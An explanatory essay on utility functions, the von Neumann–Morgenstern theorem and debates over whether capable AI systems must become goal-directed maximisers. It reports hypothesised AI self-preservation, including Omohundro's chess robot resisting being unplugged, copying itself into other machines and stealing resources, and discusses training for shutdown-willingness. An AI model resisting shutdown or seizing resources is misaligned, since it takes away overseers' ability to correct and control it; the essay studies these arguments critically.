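# Goal-directed behaviour and utility functions: what it takes for a system to have one

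## What is a utility function, and what counts as goal-directed behaviour?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person or system prefers more. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose among goods and gambles. Philosophers use them to work out what it takes for preferences to be consistent. Artificial intelligence researchers use them to model machines that act on their own. Such a machine estimates what each of its possible actions would lead to and takes the one that scores best.

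Much of the writing about advanced AI uses this model to make strong predictions, such as that a capable enough machine would try to stop people from switching it off. Critics reply that the model may fit few of the machines people actually build. The two sides often mean different things by "having a utility function", so definitions matter more than usual here.

### Preferences, outcomes and policies

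To prefer A to B is to rank A above B as something to choose. An agent (anything that makes choices) can also be indifferent, ranking neither above the other. People have long disagreed about what this ranking consists of. Economists who hold the "revealed preference" view identify a preference with a disposition to choose, so people by definition prefer whatever they would pick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference can often be ignored for people, who plainly make judgements, but it matters for machines, because we can observe a machine's choices and still doubt that anything like a judgement lies behind them.

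An outcome is whatever the preferences rank. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to move to a boat or stay in their home town. The person cannot control whether the boat is seaworthy. Their action and the boat's condition together determine the outcome: life on a boat with storm damage, life on a boat without it, or life as usual. The person chooses an action because of how they rank these outcomes.

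An outcome can be defined narrowly or broadly. For a chess player, it might be just the result of the game, or it might be the whole history, meaning the full sequence of states, observations and actions up to a given time. A player who ranks whole histories can prefer winning by a brilliant sacrifice to winning because the opponent's clock ran out. A policy specifies what a system does, or the probability of each action it might take, in every situation it could meet. Most of those situations never arise, so even a long record of a system's behaviour shows only part of its policy. If outcomes can be whole histories, any policy fits some utility function.

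### What the numbers mean

If an agent can rank a finite list of outcomes, ties included, we can give each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and tied outcomes get equal ones. For a chess player who prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, the numbers could be 1, 0.6 and 0, or 100, 3 and 2. Numbers that represent only the order are called "ordinal" utilities, and they are enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain.

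A ranking of outcomes is not enough for choosing between risks, because it doesn't settle how far apart the outcomes are in value. Suppose a chess player can take a certain draw or try a risky line of play that wins half the time, draws 30% of the time and loses 20% of the time. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.6 and a loss 0, the risky line averages 0.68, which is better than the draw. If a draw scores 0.9 instead, the ranking is the same, but the risky line averages 0.77, which is worse than the draw.

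The usual method, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, uses gambles as a measuring instrument. Keep the win at 1 and the loss at 0. Then offer the player a choice between a sure draw and a bet that yields either a win or a loss, and adjust the chance of winning until the player no longer cares which to take. If that happens when the bet has a 60% chance of winning, the draw is 60% of the way up the scale, and its utility is 0.6. The sharp line then has an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

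0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68.

This beats the 0.6 of the sure draw, so the player should go for the sharp line.

The 0.6 need not match the rules of chess. Tournaments award half a point for a draw, and this player values one slightly more than that. A player who needs only a draw to win a match might demand a 90% chance of winning the game before giving up the draw. For that player, the draw is worth 0.9 and the sharp line is a mistake. The utilities therefore already reflect each player's caution. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post on the uses and abuses of the theory, makes the same point with an example about money, in which people who refuse to stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000 have a utility for $100 that exceeds the expected utility of the bet. Subtracting a further penalty for risk would count the same caution twice.

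### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the example has assumed that the player rates gambles by expected utility. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption follows from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between "lotteries", which are gambles with known probabilities. A certainty counts as a lottery with one prize.

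Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also considers A at least as good as C. Together, these conditions let the agent rank all lotteries in a single order with no loops.

Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good outcomes, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. This means that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which means accepting a small chance of death for $10. Many of the same people reject continuity at first because they believe they would never make that trade.

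Independence requires that the choice between two lotteries not depend on the parts they share. If B is at least as good as A, then a coin flip between B and some third prize is at least as good as a coin flip between A and that same prize. People regularly violate this condition, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Suppose a draw has 100 tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money can produce both choices.

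The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) contains a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line.

The chess example shows why this works. Continuity guarantees that some bet between a win and a loss is exactly as good to the player as a draw, and the chance of winning that bet, here 60%, is the draw's utility. Independence means that the player can replace a draw with this bet inside any larger gamble without making the gamble better or worse. Replacing the draw in the sharp line leaves a bet with only wins and losses, in which the chance of winning is 50% plus 60% of 30%, or 68%. (This step also assumes that a two-stage gamble is as good as a single gamble with the same overall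 chances.) The sure draw becomes a 60% bet in the same way. The axioms also imply that, of two bets with the same prizes, the player prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize, so the player chooses the sharp line. An expected utility of 0.68 therefore means that a gamble is as good to the player as a 68% chance of winning.

The choice of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 200 and subtract 100, a win becomes 100, a loss −100 and a draw 20. The sharp line is now worth 36 and still beats the draw. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant leaves every choice unchanged, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is hotter. The relative sizes of the gaps also stay the same, so the draw is still 60% of the way from loss to win. A utility of zero has no special meaning. The raw numbers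 of two agents cannot be compared, so a program that scores a win at a million does not necessarily have a stronger preference for winning than one that scores it at 1.

Few choices come with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by proving a similar theorem from a longer list of axioms. In his version, the agent's preferences among actions determine both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which on the standard reading are the agent's beliefs.

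The axioms put almost no limit on what an agent prefers. An agent that ranks worlds by the amount of dust in them can satisfy all four. An agent that satisfies them is usually called coherent. The theorem does not show that any real agent is coherent, or close to it, so this has to be tested by observation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned at length before answering.

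### Three things that "it has a utility function" can mean

The theorem shows that an agent whose choices fit a certain pattern can be described as maximising expected utility, but it doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and need not do so explicitly or even have the concept. A system has a utility function in this thin sense if some utility function describes its choices.

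People also use the phrase for a design objective, the quantity that a system's makers programmed it to compute or trained it to increase. They also use it for an internal objective, a representation of what counts as good that the system contains and uses when it chooses. People discussing AI easily switch between these senses because all of them apply at once in the most familiar imaginary cases. In real systems, one sense can apply without the others, and noughts and crosses provides a simple example.

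Suppose a programmer writes a game-playing program that looks ahead through every possible continuation of the game, scores a win at 1, a draw at 0.6 and a loss at 0, and makes the move with the best score. This program has an internal objective. The programmer then runs it on every possible position, saves the chosen moves in a table, and writes a second program that only looks up the position and plays the move listed for it. The two programs play identically, so any utility function that describes the choices of one also describes the choices of the other. But the table contains only moves, not scores, and the second program doesn't evaluate how good a move or outcome is.

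Suppose the makers of a game-playing program train it by trial and error, reinforcing whatever moves came before a win, against a practice opponent that plays badly whenever it loses the centre square. The program learns to take the centre and then moves more or less at random. Its design objective is winning, but against a competent opponent, "take the centre" describes its choices much better than "win" does. The makers would have to examine the program's workings to learn whether anything inside it represents the centre as good.

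The difference matters for predicting what the programs will do when the game changes. No one could tell them apart from records of their play on the original board. If the game moves to a larger board, the look-ahead program, once it has the new rules, can apply its old scores to the new positions, but the table has no entries for them.

An influential argument about advanced AI moves from one sense of having a utility function to another. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro introduces the expected-utility theorem as a result about agents that behave "as if" they maximise something. A little later, he claims that the utility function "is critical to have explicitly represented". He connects the two with an argument about self-improvement: a system that expects to rewrite itself has a reason to spell out its present goals,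 so that later versions will still serve them. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how certain machines would develop, and it does not follow from the theorem.

### Goals and goal-directed behaviour

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to bring about a particular result across varied circumstances. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees whether the window is open or the oven is on, so its behaviour is goal-directed by this loose definition. A stone rolling into a valley fits the definition less well, since a low wall is enough to stop it permanently. Some stricter definitions require a world model, which is an internal means of predicting the results of an action, and others require the system to compare several plans by their predicted results. A program that chooses its actions by looking ahead meets these stricter definitions, but a thermostat does not.

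Meeting any of these definitions is not enough to have a utility function. The thermostat reliably produces its result, but nothing in it ranks a guaranteed 18 degrees against an even chance of 16 or 20. The people in Allais's example are deliberately trying to get money, yet their choices fit no utility function over the prizes. A utility function also specifies more than a goal does. "Win at chess" names a result, whereas the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 also determine how much risk of losing is worth taking for a win. Omohundro introduces utility functions in the lecture for a similar reason, because a chess machine that must also play checkers needs some way to weigh one game against the other.

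Three optimisers are useful test cases for these ideas. A chess program calculates how promising positions are for its own side and picks its moves accordingly. *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*, a forum post, models the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine, as having a utility function proportional to the number of paperclips in the universe. The share-price maximiser is a company commonly described as making every decision to raise its share price.

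Writers on advanced AI tend to say that goal-directed systems would plan ahead and find another route when one is blocked. These systems would also have instrumental goals, which they pursue because they help with something else: staying switched on, gathering resources, and keeping anyone from altering their goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the lecture, attributes these instrumental goals to almost all sufficiently advanced systems. The lecture's example is a robot built only to play chess, which Omohundro expects to resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

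## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

Every policy maximises some utility function if that function can depend on whole histories, so calling a system a utility maximiser in this sense gives us no information about what it will do. The description becomes informative once we limit what the utility function can depend on, and much of the disagreement is about what could justify a limit.

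### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a simple recipe. Take any policy. For every history h, and every action a that the system could take next, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not.

The total is the sum of the scores over time. The policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so no other way of acting can achieve a higher total.

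One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose the robot can jerk its arm left, jerk it right or hold it still, and its program is a fixed list of movements that begins left, left, right. Let the utility function U give 1 point for each step at which a robot's movement matches that list. Over the first three steps, the twitching robot scores 3, a robot that went left, right, right would score 2, and one that held still would score 0. The twitching robot maximises U perfectly, but U is just a copy of its program.

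The recipe needs a small change when actions affect how long the system lasts. If the policy walks the robot off a cliff at the third step, a robot that stops short loses one point but survives to earn many more, so it outscores the policy. The solution is to give a score of 1 to any complete history in which every action matches the policy and 0 to all other histories, so that following the policy guarantees the maximum score.

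Policies that involve chance are a little harder to describe this way. The expected utility of flipping a coin between two actions is the average of their expected utilities, so it is never higher than that of the better action. No utility function can therefore make flipping the coin the single best choice. It can make both actions equally good, but then always taking the same one is just as good as flipping. If the history includes how the coin landed, the history determines the action and the original recipe works.

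Shah adds an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and another that follows a randomly generated policy. None of these agents is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see the twitching robot as having preferences at all. Shah argues that even intelligence would not rule out such cases, because a robot could contain an excellent world model that had no influence on its twitching. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from any theorem about expected utility.

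The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem excludes some preferences, but most of its axioms are about lotteries. If the result of every action is certain, an observer never sees the system choose between lotteries, and the only requirement left is that its ranking of outcomes has no loops. When the outcomes are whole histories, we can always rank the history that actually happened first, so any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function.

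So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it will resist being switched off. Shah points out that Omohundro's argument for such resistance begins by assuming that the system has goals. Shah makes an exception for a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and Shah expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

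### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when thinking about people. The choices in Allais's example fit no utility function over the three sums of money. But someone who made them might explain that winning nothing feels much worse after turning down a certain $2,400. This splits "nothing" into two outcomes. Suppose the person values money at face value and finds "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as bad as losing $1,000. The first gamble is then worth

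0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399,

which is just less than the sure 2,400. In the other pair of options nothing is certain, so there is no sure thing to regret, and the larger prize wins by 825 to 816. Both choices now maximise expected utility.

That explanation is believable, but the same move can make any choices count as consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) illustrates the problem with two characters. One is Maurice, invented by the philosopher John Broome. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, which looks like a loop. Maurice explains that cities are boring and mountains are frightening, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If "home" and "home, as a coward" are different outcomes, the loop disappears.

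Filipović's own character, Herb, wants only a good return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Herb's loop also disappears if we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. Every option in a choice has an alternative, so any loop can be removed this way, and requiring preferences to be transitive then rules nothing out.

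James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), accepted that no series of actual choices can prove someone's preferences intransitive. Each choice happens at a different time and against different alternatives, so staying at home may not be the same option in one choice as in another. Dreier looked instead at preferences between options that the person could never choose between. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so to be consistent he must also rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is always cowardly when mountaineering is available. But he can imagine it, and if he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive.

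Filipović objects that Herb could answer all such questions correctly and his choices would still be just as circular. Broome had proposed a stricter test, under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes Herb's distinction, but it requires deciding which preferences are rational before applying the axioms that were supposed to determine this. In a variant of the Maurice case, Maurice refuses to go mountaineering and then feels silly watching a documentary about mountains at home. It is hard to say whether that feeling should count without first deciding whether his preference makes sense. Filipović concludes that if agents divide up outcomes for themselves, almost anything passes, and if someone else does it, that person needs a separate theory of which differences are worth caring about.

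Dreier's solution is harder to apply to machines because it relies on an agent that can imagine a choice and report the answer. Shah considers defining a system's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. But it is unclear how to apply this definition to an AI system without also applying it to a thermostat or a rock.

### What happens when utility can depend on less

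A small example shows how much the choice of outcomes matters. Three places, A, B and C, form a ring. At each step, a robot that runs for ever can stay where it is or move to the next place, from A to B, B to C, or C to A.

A utility function could depend only on where the robot is, giving 0 per step at A, 10 at B and 5 at C. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a discount that keeps the infinite sum finite. A robot that stays at B forever gets 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which totals 100. A robot that starts at B and keeps circling gets 10 + 4.5 + 0 + 7.29 + …, which totals about 53.5.

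Circling is also worse than staying at the best place for any other unequal values and any other discount. Starting from the best place, a robot that circles gets a weighted average of the three values, while a robot that stays gets the highest value every time. The average equals the highest value only if all three values are the same, in which case staying, circling and wandering at random are equally good. The best action at a place does not depend on when the robot gets there, so even one full lap shows that either the values are equal or the robot is not maximising.

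Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Omohundro's remark that someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. No utility function over the three cities fits these circular preferences. But if utility can depend on the whole journey, the traveller may simply like riding in taxis.

The robot's circling can also be the best policy if utility depends on its actions. If each move scores 1 and each stay scores 0, circling for ever beats every other policy. But a score that depends only on the place and the action can't make it uniquely best for a robot to start at A, do one lap and then stay at A for good. The robot moves on its first visit to A and stays on its second, but the score for each action is the same on both visits. If both choices are optimal, never leaving A and never stopping are just as good as doing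 one lap. To make the single lap uniquely best, the utility function must also take the past into account.

Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, normally uses scores of this intermediate kind. A "Markov" reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

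We can adapt one of their examples to housework. A robot visits two rooms in turn and either sweeps or dusts each one. Its owner wants one room swept and the other dusted, but doesn't mind which room gets which. Let s₁ and d₁ be the rewards for sweeping and dusting the first room, and s₂ and d₂ the rewards for the second. The two acceptable plans earn s₁ + d₂ and d₁ + s₂. The two unacceptable plans, sweeping both or dusting both, earn s₁ + s₂ and d₁ + d₂. The rewards for each pair of plans add up to the same total, s₁ + s₂ + d₁ + d₂, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

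The owner could solve this in the same way as Maurice's case, by adding what the robot did in the first room to the description of the second room. "The second room, after sweeping the first" and "the second room, after dusting the first" would then be different states, with different rewards.

Abel and colleagues also give the example of a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If its state is just its position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others. The inexpressible tasks here have several acceptable policies, but a Markov reward can single out one fixed rule for what to do in each state if we apply Shah's recipe with the current state in place of the history. It still can't separate two policies that differ only in states the robot never reaches.

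Abel and colleagues tested how common these tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that either produces a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Another result is that a robot working in two environments sometimes needs a different reward in each to express the same task, because no single reward works in both.

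Their proof that some tasks are inexpressible needed only one counterexample for each kind of task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which tasks can be expressed for three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that require caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what the system could have done as well as what it did.

This work is about what a designer can ask for, whereas Shah's construction describes a system that already exists, but the same mathematics applies to both. If utility can depend only on certain things, some behaviour will not maximise any such function, so the claim that a system maximises one could be false.

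### Replies to the construction

People who defend the expected-utility view mostly accept Shah's mathematics. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agrees that every object in the universe maximises some utility function, and asks instead when it is a good idea to model an object that way.

Another reply is that we should consider what a system would have done in other situations, as well as what it did. This matters in the setting John Wentworth and David Lorell use in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), where the result of every action is certain and only the state at some final time has value.

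A delivery robot can end its day at depot X or depot Y, and can reach either one from each of two crossroads. If it passes the first crossroads and ends up at X, we can say that it prefers X. But if it would have gone to Y from the second crossroads, a utility function over depots has to assign X at least as high a value as Y because of the first choice, and Y at least as high a value as X because of the second. The robot is then either indifferent between the depots or not maximising any such function, which a record of one day could not have shown.

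On this reply, observed behaviour is never enough by itself. The reply also works only if the utility function is restricted to final states. Shah's U already covers situations that never arise, because it scores every action after every possible history, so it can reward going to X from the first crossroads and to Y from the second. Learning more about a system's policy therefore helps only if we have some reason to treat reaching X from either crossroads as the same outcome. Some systems' policies are also hard to learn. Anyone can set up an unusual chess position and see what a chess program does, but nobody can rerun a company's last ten years under a different chief executive.

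The robot's behaviour could also be consistent if the robot is indifferent between outcomes, as with the robot on the ring. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), points out that an agent that rates all outcomes equally can do anything without being inconsistent. We could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but someone would have to decide how often is too often.

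Others reply that Shah has chosen the wrong outcomes, and that utility should depend on resources or on states that someone has reason to care about. For a bacterium searching for food, an obvious choice is the energy it gains and spends. The claim that it uses its energy efficiently could easily be false, so it is informative if true. Wentworth makes a similar point in *Coherence of caches and agents* (2024). If only long-term results count, the values of the steps along the way are no longer arbitrary. Being at a crossroads, for example, must be worth exactly as much as the best depot the robot can reach from there.

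Ngo doubts that this restriction can be made precise without excluding ordinary human goals, some of which are about histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether this has happened, since records can be lost or forged. Someone else might want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest.

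Complete snapshots also bring back the original problem. A robot that returns to A after a lap is slightly older and more worn, and it may remember the trip. If those details count, it has not returned to the same state, so its circling can fit a utility function over states after all. To avoid this, we have to ignore differences that don't matter, which raises Filipović's question of who decides what matters.

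Beliefs cause a similar problem. A robot that values only B might circle for ever because it believes that anything that stays still will be destroyed, and it would never stay still to find out otherwise. Ngo notes that we can't generally read a system's beliefs off its behaviour. If we can assume any beliefs, some strange set will make almost any behaviour look sensible. We could allow only reasonable beliefs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Ngo would rather drop formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and use the openly informal idea of goal-directedness. In a later note, Ngo was no longer confident in the post's two definitions of preference but stood by its general argument.

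The restriction can still be useful despite these objections. We can often see what a particular system needs or what its makers want from it, so a rough list of relevant outcomes may be good enough. But that list comes from our knowledge of the system, not from the theorem. In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, one critic asks why we should expect a superintelligence to be the kind of maximiser that the restriction picks out. The answer would have to depend on how people build and train such systems. If people keep the ones that achieve results in the world, those systems may well care about results. Shah thinks people may have reasons to build goal-directed systems, but treats this as a separate argument that depends on evidence about people.

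## Do capable systems have to become expected-utility maximisers?

The usual argument that capable systems must become expected-utility maximisers is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences conflict, and a capable agent would presumably prevent this. The risk of exploitation does give some systems a reason to remove some inconsistencies. But the argument doesn't show that a capable system must satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it doesn't apply to a system that has no preferences.

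### Losing money in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly makes and that leaves it worse off than if it had made none. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with an apple and a dollar. It pays one cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but only 97 cents, and after 33 such laps it has an apple and one cent.

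Decision theorists say that one strategy dominates another if it never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Keeping the apple and refusing every trade dominates going round in circles. The coherence argument turns this into a prediction about AI:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.
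3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Every policy maximises some utility function over histories. People are therefore wrong to infer, as they often do, that an expected-utility maximiser will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off. There are also problems with the argument that capable systems must become expected-utility maximisers.

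The fruit example supports only part of the argument, because a ranking without loops doesn't determine how an agent chooses between gambles. The agent in the example is also very short-sighted. It could refuse the first trade if it looked ahead to all three, or refuse another round of trades if it remembered the last one. The argument needs other money pumps to establish the other axioms, and an agent can easily escape the one for completeness.

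### Options that an agent can't compare

An agent violates completeness if it can't compare two options. Suppose it has no preference between a concert ticket and a theatre ticket. If it were indifferent, it would consider the two equally good, and adding a cent to either would make it prefer that one. If it can't compare them, it still has no preference between the theatre ticket and a concert ticket plus a cent, even though it prefers the concert ticket plus a cent to the concert ticket alone. A utility function can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give the theatre ticket the same number as both concert options, which need different numbers.

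This agent looks easy to exploit. It starts with the concert ticket and a cent, and swaps them for the theatre ticket, since it has no preference against doing so. Then it swaps the theatre ticket for a concert ticket, which leaves it where it started but a cent poorer.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid such losses by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the concert ticket and the cent, the agent refuses a concert ticket on its own and keeps the theatre ticket. It never preferred the concert to the theatre, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

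An agent with transitive preferences can follow this rule without ever refusing an improvement. The rule ensures that it never holds anything worse than an option it has turned down. Suppose it is offered something better than what it holds. If the new option were worse than one it had turned down, then by transitivity what it holds would also be worse than that option, which the rule has already prevented. The fruit-trading agent's preferences form a loop, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Once it has swapped its apple for a cherry, it can obey the rule only by refusing a banana, because it prefers the apple to the banana, even though it also prefers the banana to the cherry. So a loop in an agent's preferences can force it to choose between losing money and acting against a preference, but a gap in them does not.

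Sami Petersen has worked out a formal version of such a rule for agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley adds that the usual money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they become less secure as well. More broadly, Thornley claims that the coherence argument needs a theorem showing that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, and that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show this, because it assumes completeness and isn't about losses.

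Even if the rule fills in the gaps as the agent goes along, the agent's choices depend on the order of the offers, so they don't reveal a single ranking that was there all along. Once it has given up the concert ticket and the cent, it behaves as though it ranked the theatre above the concert. If it had instead started with a theatre ticket and a cent and swapped them for a concert ticket, it would then have refused a theatre ticket without the cent, as though it ranked the concert higher.

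If a machine had no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later, it would have no reason to give anything up to change the time. Thornley therefore thinks that training AI systems to have incomplete preferences is a promising way to keep them willing to shut down, though it would take deliberate effort. Thornley accepts that systems trained in standard ways might still act like expected-utility maximisers for other reasons, and that systems that don't could still be dangerous.

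### Is every loss worth avoiding?

A capable agent might tolerate an inconsistency even when it does put the agent at a disadvantage. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the post in which Rohin Shah describes the twitching robot, gives a version of the argument that allows for this. If people could spot an inconsistency in a machine much smarter than themselves, the machine could presumably spot it too, so it should have removed any inconsistencies we could notice and exploit. But it might keep others if fixing them would take more resources than it saved.

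The fruit-trading agent, for instance, loses three cents per cycle only if it meets a trader who offers the right swaps in the right order. It could avoid the loss without changing its preferences by refusing to deal with anyone who offers it the same fruit twice. Guarding against one money pump is easier than forming a complete set of consistent preferences.

The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that the argument fails. Bales thinks more careful arguments can replace it, but that they also show the limits of any single model of advanced AI. Bales therefore recommends using several models, and suggests that having some idea of what goals, if any, a system is likely to develop is sometimes more useful than a formal model of how it makes decisions.

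### A pressure rather than a proof

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behaviour could in principle be coherent, but argued that coherence is still relevant to forecasts about AI if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7, which adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. Suppose the program contains one preference for better memberships and another for saving money, and weighs them differently in each decision. By its own standards, it is then wasting at least a dollar a week, even though an observer could say that it values exactly this sequence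 of purchases.

Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars, one chatting happily and the other arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

The pressure can work in three ways. An agent may notice the conflict and change itself. The people or selection process that produced it may favour a less wasteful version. Or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. Grace expects this to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, and is much less likely to start valuing one peculiar sequence of trades. A company that replaces its chief executive three times, each time with someone who has different plans, wastes effort it could have put into any one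 of those plans.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It evidently hasn't been strong enough to make people coherent over hundreds of thousands of years, since they still make the inconsistent choices that Allais found.

In a reply to the post, Richard Ngo, whose doubts about coherence came up earlier, objected that Grace had not explained what an internal preference is. Grace tried to define one in a footnote, but the definition relied on a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a matter of behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of a video-game character, who dies when they run out. People have something similar, since enough injuries will kill them, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not get far.

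Daniel Kokotajlo answered that if someone proved that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first, it would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that it could help with that decision, but not with understanding how the liver works. I think both points apply to utility functions, which can help predict what an agent will trade without explaining how it works inside.

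Shah and Grace turned out to agree on most things. They split the argument into two steps, the first from being intelligent to having goals at least weakly, and the second from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Shah had argued that logic alone could not establish the first step, whereas the pressure Grace described acts on the second. Grace suspected that a system with no goals at all faces no such pressure. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, likewise describes a "non-zero pressure" on systems that are already slightly goal-directed. Shah thought that a superintelligent system would probably care about things, but was less sure about a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists.

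Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, had interpreted the coherence arguments similarly in a review of Shah's post. On this reading, they start from an agent that already has goals and conclude that expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model it. Kosoy thought that supporters had always meant this, and that Shah had therefore refuted a claim they weren't making. But Kosoy agreed that the conclusion is empty without further limits on the utility function, and that the existing theorems are a poor basis for studying goal-directed behaviour.

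Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about whether an intelligent system could do without goals. Shah pointed out that Google Maps plans routes without seeking power or resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a map that somebody gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model would show that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system can model resources as useful without acting to get them, as a robot with an accurate world model that only twitches would. The argument also needs a reason to expect the system to use its model to bring about results.

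### What training can add

Yudkowsky later supplied such a reason in the comments on Shah's post. Reinforcement learning typically scores a system on the results it achieves. A system that runs in circles scores lower, so training tends to remove the circling. Natural selection works in much the same way against animals that waste energy. Training would also remove a preference for circular trades, which a system could in theory have.

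Another commenter answered that this is a good argument, but that it has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the system. The second is that, if so, a very capable system will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough by itself, and Yudkowsky had supplied the first by pointing out that developers increasingly train AI using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the system's final answer or finished code is correct.

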